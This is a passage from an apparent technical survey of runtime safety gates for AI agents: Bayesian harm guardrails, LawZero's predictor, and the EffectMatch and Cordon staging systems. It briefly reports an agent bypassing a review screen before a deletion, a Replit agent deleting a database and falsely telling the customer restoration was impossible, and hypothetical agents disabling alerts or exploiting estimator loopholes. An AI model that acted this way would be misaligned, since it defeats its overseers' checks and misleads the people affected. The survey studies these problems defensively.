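The guarantee requires a very low cutoff. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. The gate then has to include theories with a weight of only one in 2,000, and any one of them can be enough to block an action.

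### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features earned a point, and each reward also included random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updated these probabilities after every reward.

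If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded, which ended the episode and counted as a death. The researchers set this level close to the average reward they expected from the best action, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected all ten actions. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with different values of $C$, the highest harm probability that a guardrail would accept.

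| Guardrail | Number it compares with $C$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The real harm probability, which a practical gate can't know | Almost no deaths at small $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average | The average over all theories, by posterior weight | No deaths at small $C$, frequent deaths at larger $C$, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Cautious set | The highest prediction among theories that pass the cutoff $\alpha$ | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |
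| Single cautious theory | The prediction of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the set with a low $\alpha$ |

The last guardrail comes from a simpler bound for independent observations, an assumption that the bandit breaks.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious set contained many theories, and the guardrail rejected almost every action. Few episodes ended in death, but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, only the most plausible theories counted, so the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent earned more but died often. At $C = 0.1$, the highest values of $\alpha$ also reduced the reward, because early deaths left less time to earn it. For values of $\alpha$ in between, the cautious set performed much like the plain average, sometimes a little better or worse.

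That is a modest gain for the added complexity, and the guarantee covers only very small, and therefore very cautious, values of $\alpha$. Each hidden list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the proposition requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 for $\delta = 5\%$ and guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 1/1,024.

At larger cutoffs, the bound held more often in practice than the proposition guaranteed. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, large cutoffs usually gave a bound below 50%. The overall rate was high because the bound held more often for less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

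### Risk over many steps

The guardrail with the true theory made no prediction errors, yet at $C = 0.1$ its agent often died. The limit applied to each step separately. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93.$$

This is the worst case the limit allows, and many actions will be safer than the limit requires. To keep the total risk below 10% even in the worst case, the limit must be about 0.4% per step for 25 steps and about 0.01% for 1,000 steps.

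Uncertainty about the theory accumulates differently. The proposition covers all steps at once, so the gate incurs $\delta$ only once, however long the agent runs. If the highest prediction in the cautious set never exceeds $\varepsilon$ for an action that the gate allows, then over $h$ steps

$$P(\text{any harm}) \le \delta + h\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\delta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the total is at most 3.5% over 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the formula gives 101%, which is no guarantee.

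A gate could instead keep a running total of the agent's estimated risk and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit. This lets the agent take one necessary 2% risk if its other actions carry almost none. Someone still has to decide when the total resets. If it resets with every task, an agent that handles 1,000 customers a day can stay within the limit on each task and still cause harm most days.

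Long-range forecasts like those Zhao and colleagues tested each cover a single later action, so they don't give the combined risk of all the steps up to it.

### Theories that leave out the truth

The bound requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when it has none. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings back and forth without ever settling, at times putting almost all the weight on one wrong theory and at times on the other.

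If every theory in a gate had been built on the assumption that the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard also applied to its API, all of them would have predicted that the deletion could be reversed, and the gate would have allowed it even at the most cautious cutoff.

Adding more theories makes this less likely but worsens overcaution. Two theories may agree about everything the agent normally sees and differ only about a rare disaster. Ordinary data can't separate them, so the more pessimistic one keeps its share of the weight and continues to block actions. Bengio and colleagues list this problem first among their open problems, and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. The paper proves that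 the agent's own policy will not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

### Computing the weights

The bandit had only 1,024 theories, so a computer could check them all. A theory of a company's systems would be too large to write out, and the number of possible theories is enormous. This creates three more of the open problems: how to estimate the weights efficiently, how to find a cautious but plausible theory while the agent waits, and how to work with theories that describe only part of the world. For the first two, Bengio and colleagues suggest doing most of the computation in advance by training a neural network.

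The probabilities that language models give are not always consistent with each other. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate requests, he asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden explanation, and the probability of the event given each explanation. The event's probability should equal the average of its probabilities under each explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, these two figures differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

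Consistent answers can still be wrong, but in every model the inconsistent ones tended to be further from the truth. A gate could therefore estimate a risk both ways and hold the action when the results disagree. However, Potash's questions had true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so they give no evidence about whether a model can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, which a gate with a strict limit requires.

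Any network that estimates the risk will also make errors, and an agent may learn to find them. How to correct for these errors and make sure the agent hasn't found loopholes in the estimator is another open problem.

### Tampering with the record of harm

A gate's evidence about harm comes from records, such as outage alerts. Two theories might differ only in that the first sets $H$ to 1 when an outage happens and the second sets it to 1 when the monitoring system records an outage. While the monitoring works, both make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favour either. If an agent switches off the alerts and then causes an outage, the record shows no harm. The second theory predicted this, so it gains weight, and the first, which is correct, may lose most of its weight.

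The cautious set gives some protection before this happens. With a low enough cutoff, it will probably contain both theories as long as the records are accurate. If the correct theory also counts tampering as harm, the gate can block the first attempt. Once a failure gets through, the gate relies on misleading evidence, even if the failure was accidental, such as a full disk that stops the log.

The gate's definition of harm must also include tampering. The last open problem is how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a variable whose probability the gate can estimate, which again raises the problem of competing definitions of harm. Bengio and colleagues propose giving weight to several readings of the rule, so that one plausible reading on which an action is harmful could be enough to block it.

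### LawZero's guardrail

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first be used to estimate whether another AI system's action could cause harm and to block the action if the risk is too high.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, using data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it should have no incentive to understate a risk to bring about a particular outcome.

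The guardrail compares the probability of harm $H$ if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. Write $Q$ for the predictor's estimate, $c$ for the context and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The system withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \ge \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that the designers choose. This scale makes small risks count heavily. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, but allow one that raises it from 50% to 60%. It also assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which fails for the car that must steer around an obstacle.

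This rule uses a single estimate that averages over theories and builds a margin for error into the threshold. This makes it closer to the bandit guardrail that used the average than to the cautious set.

The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that this product would be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users through 100 misjudged messages each. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, all 10,000 would occur together with probability $10^{-20000}$. Errors in a real model are rarely independent, since one blind spot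 could cause all of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but according to the paper, neither of its two quantities can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem also concerns only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a wrong guess about a volume identifier. A limit on the risk of each answer also does not guarantee a limit on their combined risk. The paper treats a limit on combined risk as a separate condition that designers must check or assume, and leaves methods such as a running risk budget to future work.

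LawZero is still building the system. The 2026 paper states what transforming the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product, though its immediate goal was a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

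At LawZero's launch, Bengio said a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with $40 million, and Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

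## Running an action and checking its result before it is committed

With staging, the gate checks an action's result instead of predicting it. The gate lists the changes the action made, including any that nobody predicted, compares them with what someone approved, and then commits or discards them. In a database, the changes stay in an open transaction and don't take effect for other programs until they are committed. For files, the gate can give the agent a separate copy of a folder and move the changes into the real one after the check.

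### Invoice 4711, step by step

EffectMatch, the staging gate that Zhang and colleagues built, handles the invoice example on a PostgreSQL database as follows:

1. The application approves one change: the status of invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid".
2. The agent proposes a database command. EffectMatch ties the approval to this one execution and to the current state of the task.
3. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could cause a lasting change.
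4. The command runs in an open transaction and reports success. A trigger also inserts a notification.
5. EffectMatch reads the records of the transaction, which list both writes, and compares them with the approval.
6. The two don't match, so EffectMatch rolls back both writes. The invoice is still pending, and there is no notification.
7. EffectMatch saves the rejection, so that no later program starts reconciling accounts because the command reported success.

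Some triggers normally run only at commit. EffectMatch forces them to run before step 5, while it can still undo what they write.

The approved outcome $A$ is the list of lasting changes that the application accepts from this execution, and the execution outcome $E$ is the list of lasting changes that the execution made. Both are multisets, in which order doesn't matter but repeats do, so two identical payments differ from one. In the example,

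$$A = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid}\}, \qquad E = A \uplus \{\text{insert notification for 4711}\},$$

where $\uplus$ combines the entries of two multisets. The comparison has three possible verdicts:

- exact, if $E$ is complete and $E = A$
- diverged, if $E$ is complete and $E \neq A$
- indeterminate, if the gate can't establish that $E$ is complete

A missing change counts as diverged, just like an extra one. Dependent steps can go ahead only after an exact verdict.

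This avoids having to define harm, because the gate rejects every change that isn't in $A$. But someone has to list every acceptable change before each action, and the gate also rejects harmless changes that aren't listed. If the company wants a notification sent for every paid invoice, no invoice gets paid until someone adds the notification to $A$. The gate also doesn't check whether the changes in $A$ should be allowed. If the application approves a fraudulent invoice, the payment still gets an exact verdict because it matches $A$.

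The verdict also depends on how much detail the lists contain. In the invoice example, counting the writes to each table is enough, since one update was approved and the records show an update and an insertion. But counts can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name, so for the database tests Zhang and colleagues compared the values as well. They also had to choose between listing every write and listing only the net change. If a command changes a price and then changes it back, a list of every write has two entries, while a list of net changes is empty.

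### Who writes the approval

If the agent wrote $A$, the check would only establish that the agent had done what it intended. In one of the test tasks, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order of a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. The correct outcome is to cancel the case, refund its price of 35 to the order's original payment methods, and leave the phone alone. A call to "cancel order" specifies none of this. An agent that misread the request and refunded the phone too would put both refunds in $A$, and the verdict would still be exact.

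The agent must not supply $A$ or $E$, so the application has to work out $A$ from the request, the initial data and its business rules before the action runs. EffectMatch takes $E$ from the database's own records.

An approval can also be genuine but out of date. For example, a company might approve an invoice payment and then block the vendor before the payment is made. The command and the amount are the same as before, but the company would no longer approve the payment. EffectMatch rejects an approval if the task's state has changed since the approval was given. It also accepts each approval only once, so an agent can't reuse one to pay the same invoice twice.

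Writing $A$ takes work and sometimes interpretation. In one database task, the detailed instructions implied that a company should end up with nine employees, but the number in the last sentence was ten. Zhang and colleagues chose nine. They wrote approvals by hand for only three of the 21 tasks in that benchmark. Ten of the others needed further setup or business rules, and five involved changes such as new triggers or permissions, which the comparison didn't cover.

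### Certifying the observation boundary

The comparison is useful only if $E$ is complete. If the trigger had contacted another company's server instead of inserting a row, the database's records would have shown only the approved update, and rolling back the transaction wouldn't have undone the request.

Before running a command, EffectMatch classifies every route by which the command could cause a lasting change. It can observe a route, such as writes to a table, by recording them all, or it can confirm that something blocks the route, such as a network restriction. The PostgreSQL version rejects any command that could reach an unregistered function, an unsupported extension or a table in another database. EffectMatch repeats the check just before commit because permissions may have changed in the meantime.

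The tables it observes don't depend on the task. In the database tests, it covered 11 to 13 tables, including ones the agent had no reason to change. It covered these too because a check of the invoice table alone would have missed the notification.

A developer still has to list the channels out of the database, but this list is much shorter than a list of harmful commands because one entry for a table covers every command that could write to it. The developer can also keep the list short by giving the agent's database account very few permissions. A shell with open internet access has far more channels, and certifying them all would be difficult.

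Zhang and colleagues tested the certification on five kinds of configuration and don't present the list as exhaustive. The certification also relies on administrators leaving certain functions and permissions unchanged while a command is running.

### What the tests found

The main tests used database tasks and simulated business tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. Each case ran three times. The table compares EffectMatch with running the same commands without a check.

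| Tasks | Source of the approved outcome | Correct results kept by EffectMatch | Wrong results committed without a check | Wrong results committed with EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | Written independently | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| 12 business tasks | Written independently | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| 206 business tasks | Saved from an earlier correct run | 618 of 618 | 492 of 492 | 0 of 492 |

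The researchers injected all of these faults themselves. In the database tasks, they added a write to an unrelated table, left out a requested row or altered a value. In the twelve business tasks, they left out or repeated a call, added one to a price, refund or total, or changed a customer's email address. Four faults on twelve tasks make 48 combinations, but repeating a call changed the result in only three tasks, which leaves 39. Running each of these three times gives the 117 wrong results.

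The perfect scores therefore show that the comparison works when $A$ is right and $E$ is complete. They don't measure how often real agents and databases produce such faults. The 206-task test is also weaker than its size suggests, because its approvals were copied from correct results. It didn't test whether anyone could have written them in advance.

A simpler gate, a tool-call rule written in AgentSpec, stopped all nine runs in which the command itself contained an unapproved write, but none of the 27 in which the database produced the fault. Another simple gate discarded the changes whenever a tool reported an error. On the twelve business tasks, it accepted all 117 wrong results because none came with an error, and it rejected 12 correct ones because a harmless repeated call had caused an error message.

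Zhang and colleagues made 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A gate that decides before execution, however good its judgment, has to treat both cases in a pair alike, so if it allows $x$ of the harmless cases, it can stop at most $38 - x$ of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed both cases in eight pairs and withheld approval from both in the other 30. Inspecting the results of execution distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

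The researchers tested which parts of EffectMatch were necessary by removing them one at a time and introducing a fault that the missing part should have caught. The full system stopped the fault in all 20 runs of each test, while the system without the part let it through every time.

| Part removed | What happened in all 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete observation | An extra write was missing from $E$, so it was committed |
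| Check of who gave the approval | An approval from the wrong source was accepted |
| Limit of one use per approval | A reused approval caused a second external effect |
| Saved record of a mismatch | A later step ran despite the mismatch |
| Link between the check and the checked result | After checking an invoice marked "paid", the system committed one marked "cancelled" |
| Second check of the boundary | A result was committed after the permissions had changed |

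Each fault targeted the missing part, so these tests show that the rest of the system doesn't compensate for it, but not which faults are likely in practice.

In another test, live agents using DeepSeek models or OpenAI's Codex worked on six of the business tasks. All 108 runs produced the correct result, so there were no mistakes for EffectMatch to catch. But in three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the agent never called the tool that finished the task, and its correct work stayed in the private copy, which can't happen without a staging gate. The researchers made the check start automatically when the agent stopped, and the three reruns succeeded.

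### Other backends and running cost

EffectMatch sorts the systems an agent can change by how much control they give the gate. A "promotable" system can hold a result for inspection and later commit exactly that result. Databases can do this, and so can services that let users save a draft before publishing it. A "mediated" system can't hold a result, but the gate has the only credentials for it and writes each request itself from $A$, so the agent can't add anything to the request. An "opaque" system offers neither form of control. For mediated and opaque systems, the gate has to look up the result after it has taken effect.

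On MySQL, a second database, EffectMatch committed all 40 correct results and rejected all 40 with an extra write and all 40 with a missing write. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated phone tasks, the injected fault was an unrequested reminder. EffectMatch rejected all 12 runs with this fault. Without EffectMatch, all 12 passed the benchmark's own checks, which only tested whether the agent had reached the goal.

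The GitHub test used a weaker check. After changing an issue, the gate read it again and compared its title, text, status, labels and assignees with the intended values. It detected all 40 titles that had changed by another route and blocked the next step. But it couldn't restore the old title or determine whether the agent's request had caused the change.

The checks are fast. On 18 business tasks, staging and comparison made execution take 4.35 times as long, but this added only about one millisecond because the simulated operations were so short. Certifying the boundary raised the median time of a PostgreSQL operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which is still far less time than SeerGuard needs for a forecast.

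EffectMatch keeps the tables it observes locked from its first reading until commit or rollback, so that nobody else can change the data it is comparing. Other programs can easily wait 29 milliseconds to write to those tables, but not half an hour while an employee reads the list of changes. A separate copy is more practical than an open transaction for slow reviews, though the original may change during the review.

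### Checking a whole task at once

A gate that stages one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several actions, as the sandbox that Zhao and colleagues used can. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) therefore treats the whole task as the unit to commit or undo.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built on this principle. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they may send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

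Cordon makes local changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read and build on in later steps. It holds outgoing messages in an "effect outbox". It also records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log file even if the message no longer contains the key word for word. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the changes, messages and records together.

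Cordon checks results against general rules rather than against an approved outcome. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination, and a task may not delete more than a set number of files. Nobody has to write an approval for every task, but a bad result that breaks no rule will pass.

The researchers built 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful effect. Without a gate, all 45 effects went through. Gates modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time and detected another five afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. As with EffectMatch, the same people designed the gate and the faults it was tested on. On two standard benchmarks without attacks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon raised the average time per workflow across the 45 from 26 to 31 seconds when every approval request was granted.

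Discarding a staged change also leaves less behind than repairing a real one. In tests with failed agent runs, rolling back with Cordon left no differences in the files. Restoring them with Git, a version-control system, left a median of 73 differences, because Git's restore command ignores files it isn't tracking.

These guarantees apply only to operations that go through Cordon and whose effects it can observe. If a plugin can't describe what it will change, Cordon either blocks it or records that the operation was outside Cordon's control.

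### Previews of planned changes

Engineers who manage cloud infrastructure have long used a related check. With Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, they describe the servers, databases and networks they want in a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform then reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the file and lists the changes that would make them match. A person or a program can check this list before any changes are made. Railway's screen for reviewing infrastructure changes, which the agent at PocketOS bypassed, served the same purpose.

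A preview is easier to produce than a staged result because nothing has to run. But it lists only the changes the tool itself would make. If the cloud provider's systems respond with a further change, as the database trigger did, the preview may not show it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a similar feature called change sets, and its *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a preview doesn't guarantee the update will succeed.

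A preview goes stale when the infrastructure changes between the preview and the update. By default, Terraform makes a fresh plan just before applying it, but a user can also save a plan and apply it later. According to an answer to kansberry's forum question about the error "Saved plan is stale", Terraform numbers each new version of its own record of the infrastructure and rejects a saved plan if the number has changed since the plan was made.

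This test detects changes made through Terraform but can miss others. If a colleague deletes a server on the provider's website, the number on Terraform's record stays the same until Terraform next updates the record. An older version of the documentation, HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, presents this as useful because a saved plan makes exactly the approved changes even when the real infrastructure has changed.

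Guaranteeing that a saved plan makes only the approved change is reasonable for a gate on actions, but it leaves a serious gap in a gate on outcomes. Suppose someone approves a plan to delete one of two copies of a database, and a colleague then deletes the other copy by hand. The saved plan still makes only the approved change, but that change now deletes the company's last copy.

Some versions of these tools have stricter checks. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan if someone applies another one first or otherwise modifies Terraform's record, according to *Run modes and options*. When a user executes one change set for a group of resources, AWS deletes the others. Its standard change sets compare the new configuration only with the last one deployed, so they miss changes made by hand. In November 2025, AWS added a type that also compares both configurations with the actual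 infrastructure (AWS, 2025). This comparison still reflects the infrastructure only at the time of the preview, whereas EffectMatch prevents later changes by locking the tables until it commits.

### Effects that can't be staged

A gate can stage a change only if it controls the system where the change takes place, or if that system can hold the change before committing it. An email server outside the company can't deliver a message provisionally, and most payments can't be made provisionally either. The gate can still hold back the request and check an email's text and address, but it can't check what the recipient will do after reading it.

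Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether a system can delay or undo them. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because the agent needs the real confirmations to continue and Atomix can cancel the reservations later. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the email.

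In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix held back all 500 that should not have gone out and released the 500 valid ones. This depended on someone having correctly classified emails as irreversible. An agent also can't get an answer to an email that is still in the queue, so a task that depends on the answer has to be split in two, with a commit in between. If a task ends with two irreversible effects, holding them back can't prevent the first from succeeding and the second from failing.

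Cancelling a hotel reservation doesn't necessarily undo all its consequences. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another guest. Mohammadi and colleagues note that outsiders can observe effects like a reservation before Atomix cancels them.

After an action has taken effect, the gate can still look up what happened and prevent further damage. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection fails before the answer arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through, so the verdict is indeterminate. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, simple workflows that resent a request after losing the response duplicated the effect in all 20 runs. EffectMatch doesn't resend the request, and it blocks every step that depends on the payment until someone establishes the outcome. Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

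A system can also compensate for an effect, for example by refunding a payment or sending a correction. EffectMatch treats this as a new action that needs its own approval, which is sensible because a refund sent in error is another loss.

A company can use saved copies to undo much of what happens inside its own systems. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025. Replit restored it from saved checkpoints, although the agent had told the customer that this was impossible. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for changes made by agents, warns in the article that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. For some of these, the provider leaves time to cancel by delaying a deletion or settling a payment later.

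## Outcomes that appear only after the decision has been made

A delay before a deletion or a settlement helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. That depends on when the action runs, when anyone can first observe its effect, and when that effect becomes permanent. Staging works because the gate can check the effect before it becomes permanent. Many outcomes leave very little time for that check, and some effects are already permanent when they first become visible.

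### The time condition

Let $t_{\text{obs}}$ be the time when the effect becomes observable and $t_{\text{irr}}$ the time when it becomes irreversible. A gate that waits for observed outcomes can prevent lasting harm only if

$$d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{irr}} - t_{\text{obs}}.$$

Detection lasts from the moment the effect becomes observable until the gate registers it. A monitor that reads a ledger once an hour can take a full hour to detect an effect. The response ends when the change has been reversed, not when someone orders the reversal. If $t_{\text{irr}}$ comes before $t_{\text{obs}}$, the right side is negative and no gate of this kind is fast enough.

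Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar condition for AI agents in finance. They also show that detection takes time even with a perfect monitor if the observations are noisy, because the monitor needs several looks to tell a real change from chance. In their model, the average delay is

$$E[D] = \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta \ln(1/\alpha)}{I},$$

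where $\Delta$ is the time between looks, $\alpha$ the tolerated level of false alarms, and $I$ the information each look gives about whether something has changed. With one look a minute and $I = 1$, the average delay is 5.1 minutes at $\alpha = 1\%$ and 9.7 minutes at $\alpha = 0.01\%$. Fewer false alarms make a review queue manageable, but here they nearly double the time before the gate reacts.

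### Process safety time

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries use the same condition. Their international standard, IEC 61511, defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the protective function doesn't act. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) quotes a note that this time is a property of the process only, so a faster sensor uses up less of it but doesn't lengthen it.

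A typical protective function has a sensor that detects a problem, a logic unit that decides what to do and a final element, such as a valve, that responds. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) requires their combined response time to be shorter than the process safety time minus an allowance for imprecise trip settings. A common rule of thumb limits the total to half the process safety time. Dearden finds this arbitrary because the margin should depend on how much the equipment will slow down as valves stick and sensors get dirty. Software gates also slow down when logs arrive late or approvals pile up, so a developer should measure their response time under heavy load.

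EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* likewise calls for a fast enough response under worst-case conditions, a stricter criterion than the average delay in Nagaraj and Lee's model. The related standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, adds the full interval between two diagnostic tests to the time needed to reach a safe state.

The time available also depends on when counting starts. Suppose a cooling system fails at 12:00, the temperature reaches the trip point at 12:06, and the vessel would burst at 12:10. By the standard's definition, the process safety time is ten minutes. Dearden counts from the trip point, which gives four minutes, the only time the protective function can use. A member of the IEC 61511 committee said in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often misuse the term "process safety time", and that the committee was adding a separate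 term, "maximum equipment response time". For an agent's gate, the usable time starts at $t_{\text{obs}}$.

The condition is much harder to meet if the response depends on a person. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) gives a trained operator a 90% chance of responding successfully, provided the operator watches the process constantly, has clear indications of the problem and more than 20 minutes to act.

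### Seconds, hours and weeks

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. If it had destroyed the only copy of the data, the gate described in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) could have detected the loss, but too late to prevent it. After each step, the agent compares the state of its environment with plain-language rules, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If a rule has been broken, the agent carries out a prescribed repair and abandons the task.

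With a coding agent, AIR's check took 6.9 seconds and its repair 10.5. The bigger problem was that the check starts only after the step has finished. AIR detected all eight deletions of sensitive files and all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but it could undo none of them. It detected and repaired all 14 cases in which the agent had only copied a sensitive file to the wrong place. In simulated household tasks, where much of the damage was repairable, it detected all 143 incidents and repaired 134. After an irreversible incident, AIR can at most write a rule that blocks similar plans in future.

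Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this limit. Suppose an agent makes an instantaneous, irreversible mistake once every 1,000 days on average. The chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - e^{-365/1000} \approx 31\%,$$

however many monitors watch for it. The proof assumes that monitoring has no influence on how often such mistakes happen, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that. It is a fair assumption for monitors that learn of a mistake only when it takes effect, but not for a gate that sees the tool call before it runs.

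A payment can leave much more time. Suppose a company's bank sends payments at 17:00 and allows cancellations until then. An agent orders a payment at 10:00, and it appears in the ledger a minute later. The monitor reads the ledger hourly, an employee may need up to two hours to decide, and cancelling takes ten minutes. Together these steps take at most three hours and ten minutes, and almost seven hours are available. The same gate can be too slow for a payment ordered at 15:00, which leaves just under two hours. The company could fix this without a faster monitor by moving every payment ordered after about 13:45 to the next day's batch.

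Some harms produce evidence only after it is too late to prevent them, however quickly that evidence is checked. For example, an airline's customer-service agent wrongly tells a customer on 1 March that a trip on 15 March requires no visa. The customer can't board the flight and complains on 22 March, a week after losing the trip. The airline can then pay compensation, and it can correct the agent to help customers who haven't travelled yet.

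### How many actions precede the evidence

While the evidence is on its way, the agent keeps working. If it takes $\lambda$ actions an hour and the evidence arrives after $L$ hours, the exposure from delay is

$$N = \lambda L.$$

At 120 actions an hour and a lag of 72 hours, the agent takes 8,640 actions before the company gets any evidence about the first one. If one in 100 is harmful, that is about 86 harmful actions. If the company then needs four hours to investigate and stop the agent, it takes another 480 actions in that time. The same lag applies after a repair, so the company waits another three days for the first evidence that the repair worked.

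An action every 30 seconds is slow for software. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) measured a median of 1.53 seconds between the actions of a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small, fast model. At that pace, an agent would take about 169,000 actions in 72 hours. Larger models usually act more slowly, and few agents work around the clock, so most real exposures will be lower.

The damage can also grow in ways this count leaves out, because other agents may build on a wrong result before anyone checks it. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) studies a mathematical model of agents that exchange claims while a verifier takes several rounds to check each one. In this model, a claim has already spread by the time its correction arrives, and corrections that come too late can themselves destabilize the group's beliefs.

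A company can reduce the exposure by starting small. If the agent handles only 5% of the work for the first three days, it takes 432 actions before the evidence arrives. But a small trial also produces less evidence. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, there is about a 65% chance that none of the 432 is, and the company may then expand the agent's work because the trial showed no harm.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

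US stock exchanges have long used a gate on an observed outcome, the fall of the whole market. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), it compares the S&P 500 share index with its closing value on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | When it can trigger | Halt in trading |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | At least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | At least 15 minutes |
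| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |

The gate needs no forecast and doesn't have to find out who caused the fall, because it stops everyone.

The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as fears about COVID-19 grew. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and other securities and began the reopening process 15 minutes later. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. This account comes from a New York Stock Exchange filing that the SEC, the US market regulator, published in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021).

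A halt pauses trading and gives people time to think, but it doesn't reverse the trades that triggered it. It also doesn't stop the market from falling further afterwards. On the four days, the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%.

The delay in halting trading did measurable harm. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, halted trading by hand after a conference call, about a minute later than the stock exchanges. In that time, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts, and all of those trades remained valid. About 5,000 trades also went through on the options exchanges after the halts, but the late response did less harm there because the exchanges could still cancel the trades under existing rules, and did.

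A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt, and the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism.

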